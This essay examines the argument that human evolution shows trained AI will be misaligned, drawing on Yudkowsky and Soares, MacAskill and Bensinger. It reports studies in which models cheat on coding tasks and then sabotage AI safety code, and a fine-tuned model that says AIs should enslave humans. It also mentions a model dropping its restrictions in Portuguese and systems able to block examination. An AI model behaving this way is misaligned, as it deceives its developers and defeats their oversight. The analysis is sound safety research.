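Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the cautious version well known in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They asked what would happen if training produced a neural network that itself searched for ways to reach a goal. They used human evolution to illustrate how this goal could differ from the one in the loss function.

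Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He treated inclusive fitness as an exact and very simple loss function, and argued that even intensive training on such a function doesn't produce a mind that keeps pursuing it in new surroundings. In his view, the match between human behaviour and fitness held after farming began but broke down when contraception and other technology arrived rapidly.

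Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In Lawfare's summary of their analogy, evolution favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet humans crave ice cream and Doritos. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, compares AI developers to natural selection rather than to an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. It also predicts that any method of growing a superintelligence will run into complications, including methods with no parallel in biology. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the book barely justifies its central claim, that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however people train them.

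One of the book's examples is sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. If evolution wanted us to eat calories, sucralose defeats that goal. But *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that a personified evolution would have wanted us to reproduce. Where food is plentiful, eating too much sugar can harm health and fertility, so sucralose may help us reproduce. Evolution has no goals of its own, so whether the example shows a failure depends on which goal we assign to it.

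### Whether people pursue fitness

Contraception is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks, because people limited their families long before they had modern methods. The anthropologist David Lancy describes a study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. A forager who has to carry her young children may increase her fitness by having fewer, because she can then raise more of them, just as a bird may raise more chicks from five eggs than from eight.

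Having fewer children doesn't seem to lead to more descendants in rich countries. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a study of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but their parents ended up with fewer descendants. Sperm donation is an even clearer case. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort, but very few men try to.

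People without children could still increase their inclusive fitness by helping relatives, but few help nearly enough to make up for not having children. A niece or nephew is half as closely related to them as a child would be, so they would have to enable a brother or sister to have two extra children for each child they didn't have.

So the second premise is true if "pursue" means "try to maximize". It doesn't follow that people have lost the desires that selection favoured. Most people still want sex, good food and the company of others, and most either have children or want them.

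If the first premise means that humans behave as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness, it also contradicts the second. To make them consistent, we have to read the first as being about our ancestors and the second as being about people today. The argument then depends on how the environment changed.

### Fitness as a measure or a target

Some critics reject the first premise because they think fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't what selection is for. Suppose a breeder has 100 moths and wants pale ones. Of these, 36 have two copies of an allele for paleness, 48 have one and 16 have none. She breeds from all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. This raises the share of the pale allele from 60% to 67.5%.

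A copy of the pale allele had a 90% chance of being in a moth that bred, compared with 65% for the dark allele, so the pale allele was about 1.4 times as fit. The 1.4 measures how strongly the breeder selected for paleness, and it would be odd to say that she was selecting for fitness.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) takes a similar view of selection in general, arguing that fitness, on each of four major definitions, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. Not all definitions of selection allow this, though. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler distinguishes definitions that require differences in fitness from those that require a trait to play a causal role. Sober's "selection for" is of the second kind, so "there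 was selection for fitness" doesn't identify which trait played that role.

The trait that selection favours can also change. Some bacteria make a toxin and an antidote to it. When these bacteria are rare, they spread by killing their competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. When hardly any bacteria make the toxin, making the antidote also wastes energy, and bacteria that make neither take over. These are vulnerable to the toxin, so the cycle can begin again.

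Defenders of the argument concede that "fitness was the objective" is loose but reply that these changes aren't arbitrary. The breeder chose paleness, and the fitness of the alleles followed from her choice. In a wood, birds overlook moths that match the trees, so dark moths spread when soot blackens the trees and pale moths spread when the trees are clean. Survival and reproduction therefore seem closer to being the target than any particular colour does. AI training can also favour different behaviour at different times. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may win with a trick at first, then lose with it once its opponents learn to respond.

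The Go comparison leaves out an important difference. Winning at Go means the same thing throughout training, and we can tell who won without knowing how the game changed the network. The bacteria have no comparable score that improves as they go round the cycle.

But fitness could be both a measure and a target. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward scales each change to the network's weights. If an action earns a reward of 2, the algorithm changes the weights twice as much as it would for a reward of 1. On average, these changes also go in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. So showing that fitness is a measure isn't enough to refute the first premise. The better objection is that selection doesn't reliably increase fitness, as we saw with the prisoner's dilemma.

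### A weak version and a strong version

Much of this dispute disappears if we separate two versions of the argument:

- **Weak:** Selection can favour a behaviour because of its results in one environment, and the behaviour can continue in another environment where the results are different. So we can't assume that an AI will keep producing the results its developers wanted when its situation changes.
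- **Strong:** Evolution optimized humans for one thing, and they now do something completely different. So a trained AI will probably depart from its objective beyond recognition.

The weak version requires only that our ancestors' taste for sugar once helped them reproduce and that ours may not help us, not that fitness is a target. The strong version requires a single target and a large departure from it, and the human case doesn't clearly provide either. If selection favoured a mixture of desires, someone with one child and a demanding career may just be giving some of those desires more weight than others.

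Defenders can reply that old desires can lead to very new behaviour. Nobody in the Stone Age tried to eradicate a disease worldwide. People eventually eradicated smallpox because they learned how, not because they had evolved a new desire to. Curiosity, fear of death and concern for others were motive enough. An AI's behaviour might likewise change drastically when it gains new knowledge and options, even if its goals stay the same.

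This is a good reason not to infer safety from an AI's ordinary behaviour. But the smallpox example also gives some reason for hope, since people in the Stone Age would probably have been delighted by a cure for a deadly disease. To know whether an AI's developers would welcome its new behaviour, we need to know which goals it has, and we can't learn that from human evolution.

### Whether evolution was trying

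In his 2025 review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that evolution "wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense" to produce beings that maximize fitness in new environments. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to produce systems that behave well in new situations. They can test an AI in many environments, including ones designed to make it misbehave, and look inside it to some extent. They can shape individual minds more finely than selection can by sorting random genomes, and they can train against a desire for power, which selection often favored.

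One reply is that gradient descent has no goals either, only the people who use it do. We should therefore compare natural selection with gradient descent, and AI developers with a breeder, or with an imaginary alien who started life on Earth in the hope of getting creatures that maximize fitness. This is right, so we can't dismiss the argument merely by pointing out that evolution has no goals. But it doesn't answer the rest of MacAskill's objection, because the imaginary alien never checked on the results or corrected them.

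Some defenders of the book say that MacAskill misunderstood what the analogy is for. On their reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use it to support only the first step of a longer argument:

1. A complicated relationship connects what an AI is trained on with what it ends up wanting.
2. Some of the resulting problems are hard to notice, and some are hard to fix.
3. Some appear only after the AI has thought about its own goals or built other AIs.
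4. So nobody can remove all of these problems with anything like our present understanding.

This argument is better than the original. But the methods MacAskill lists are ways of noticing and fixing problems, so they count against its second step. Pointing to evolution doesn't help defend that step, because nobody was there to notice or fix problems.

Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention evolution. He claims that training a mind to succeed tends to give it many internal drives that together produce success in training. He sees signs of conflicting drives in today's AI systems and thinks developers' fixes don't reach the underlying causes. For example, a model may stop following its restrictions when users switch to Portuguese. He accepts that developers have tools evolution lacked, but thinks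 these tools are very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence.

MacAskill replied that even if current work is insufficient on its own, he doesn't see how anyone can be so confident that it will remain so, given more time and help from AI. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1–10%, depending on what we count. They disagree about how well the tools work, and we can't settle that by thinking about contraception.

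Selective breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is, because breeders have goals and can choose which behaviour to reward. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with domestication for this reason. Breeders who wanted tame dogs mostly got them, but intentional breeding can also have side effects. For example, pugs were bred for flat faces and struggle to breathe as a result. Dogs also never became smarter than their breeders, so we can't learn from them how well this kind of control would work on a superintelligence.

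### When mutation approximates a gradient step

Natural selection and gradient descent look very different as procedures, but a simple form of selection can approximate gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider a single neural network. At each step, a computer changes every weight by a small random amount, which it draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In one version of the procedure, it keeps the changes if the loss hasn't gone up and otherwise restores the old weights. As σ approaches zero, the average change per step is

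−(σ/√(2π)) × ∇L/|∇L|

The fraction ∇L/|∇L| gives the direction of steepest increase in the loss, so the minus sign means that the network moves downhill on average.

In the network with one weight *w* and a loss of (*w* − 3)², starting at *w* = 0, small increases in *w* reduce the loss and decreases raise it. If σ is 0.01, the procedure keeps about half of the mutations. These increase *w* by 0.008 on average, or by 0.004 when the rejected mutations are counted too. The network needs about 150 mutations to move from 0 to 0.6, which took one step of gradient descent in the earlier example.

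In this version, the average step is equally long on gentle and steep slopes. In another version, the computer keeps a mutation with probability e^(−βΔ*L*) if it raises the loss by Δ*L*, so a larger β makes the computer reject more of these mutations. The average step is then −(βσ²/2)∇*L*, which is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on small networks. For a network with 90 parameters, the average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent. The average of 100 runs did the same for a network with 7,489 parameters and eight hidden layers. Individual runs were much noisier, particularly when the procedure sometimes kept harmful mutations. With larger mutations, the average no longer matched gradient descent, although the networks could still learn unless the mutations were too large.

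The noise makes a big difference in large networks. A mutation that the strict procedure keeps moves a network with a million weights about 1,250 times as far sideways as downhill. The sideways movements cancel out only when we average over many runs.

The match depends on several conditions that wild populations rarely meet:

| In the proof | In a wild population |
|---|---|
| The loss depends only on the network's weights, for fixed training data | Fitness also depends on what other organisms do |
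| One network changes at a time | Many organisms compete, and sex mixes their genes |
| Mutations change every weight very slightly | A single mutation can disable a gene |
| The match is with the average of many runs | Human evolution happened once |

Where the match holds, the two procedures produce the same networks on average, so they should also generalize in the same way. In those cases, we can't dismiss the evolution argument just because selection uses random mutation and gradient descent doesn't. Under other conditions, the procedures can give different results. Xin Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and combine them according to how well each performs. They reported that these models tended to exploit flaws in the reward less than models trained with standard reinforcement learning.

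A bigger difference is that natural selection changes genes, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, which are more like the connections in a brain. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters, far too few to specify the strengths of the brain's roughly one hundred trillion connections. Selection on genes is therefore more like choosing how a network learns and what it is rewarded for than like training the network.

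This makes it less surprising that humans didn't evolve a desire for inclusive genetic fitness. A genome would have to make every child grow up wanting something that nobody had defined until 1964. Language models learn from text about what people want, so they can at least represent their developers' goals. But a model could understand a goal without having it, just as some people understand inclusive genetic fitness and still use contraception.

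The same difference affects the claim that AI will make a sudden leap. Soares calls this leap the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans made such a leap because they began to pass on large amounts of knowledge to the next generation. In evolution, most of what an animal learns is otherwise lost when it dies. AI developers already avoid this loss by putting most of their computing power into training one big model, not into millions of separate runs. This removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, but not the worry that the model will have the wrong goals.

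In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the character who defends the analogy accepts that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says the differences don't affect his conclusions. He also points out that evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing general intelligence. Both points are reasonable if he wants to show that a mismatch is possible, but the differences matter a great deal to whether one is likely, because they could affect how often mismatches occur.

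### The argument under each reading

| Reading | What the first premise means | Does it hold? | What follows about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Natural selection reliably drove our ancestors' inclusive fitness upwards | Nobody has shown this, and it isn't true of selection in general | Nothing, because the argument lacks a true premise |
| As-if | We can predict many of our ancestors' traits by asking what would have increased their inclusive fitness | Probably, for traits that selection had time to shape in stable conditions | Behaviour that fits an objective in training may stop fitting it elsewhere |
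| Metaphorical | Evolution was a bit like a trainer with an objective | It is a suggestive comparison | Nothing yet, but we should check whether AI training has similar problems |
| Purely causal | Among our ancestors, heritable desires for things like sweet food and sex spread because people who had them left more descendants | Very plausible | A desire or habit can outlast the conditions in which it produced the results that made it common |

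The argument might be stated in purely causal terms. Some desires spread because they led our ancestors to have more descendants. People still have those desires, but contraception and supermarkets have changed their effects. Training strengthens whatever produces good results on the training data, so it can produce an AI whose behaviour has different results in new situations.

This version leaves out the claim that fitness is an objective, which the weak conclusion doesn't need. It also makes clear that we would have to find out what training strengthened in an AI, how the AI's new situation differs from training, and whether anyone would notice the change in time.

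### From "can" to "likely"

One example is enough to show that something can happen, but it is weak evidence that it usually does. Suppose we think it equally likely that AIs end up with the wrong goals in 10% of training runs or in 90%. If human evolution were a random draw from those training runs, and it went wrong, we should raise our confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 90%.

But human evolution differs from AI training. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that it resembles training in the ways that matter, and that if it doesn't, the human mismatch had a 50% chance of happening under either hypothesis. The probability of the second hypothesis then rises only to 58%. These numbers are made up, but they show why the differences between the two processes matter more to the strong version than to the weak one.

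Examples from other species wouldn't help much in judging the argument. Moths fly into lamps and many animals eat things that harm them, so the pattern is common among evolved creatures. But all these animals came from the same kind of process, and we would still need to know how similar that process is to AI training.

### Evidence from trained models

Researchers no longer need to rely on evolution to show that a trained system can pursue something other than what its developers intended. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an AI that learned to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often still went to the corner. The flies and the specks in Fodor's pond also always occurred together, but here the researchers could separate the cheese from the corner and see which one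 the mouse went to.

The apparent purpose of training examples can affect what a language model learns, which is harder to guess from evolution. In work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure computer code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security.

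Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in 2025, using some of the company's real training environments for coding. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on its tasks, and it learned to use them. It also began to misbehave in other ways, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

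These experiments have control groups, measure how often the problem occurs, and can identify a change in training that prevents it. The analogy can't provide any of this, because nobody can rerun human evolution with different instructions. The results also count against both simple optimism and simple pessimism, since models trained to produce the same outputs generalized badly in one case and much better in another.

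These experiments still don't settle how a superintelligence would behave. The researchers chose training data or environments that made the problem likely, and the models couldn't stop them from examining the models afterwards. Bensinger is worried about systems powerful enough to prevent such an examination. To estimate how often training would go wrong for those systems, we would need to know whether the fixes keep working as models become more capable. Researchers can begin to test that on successive generations of models.
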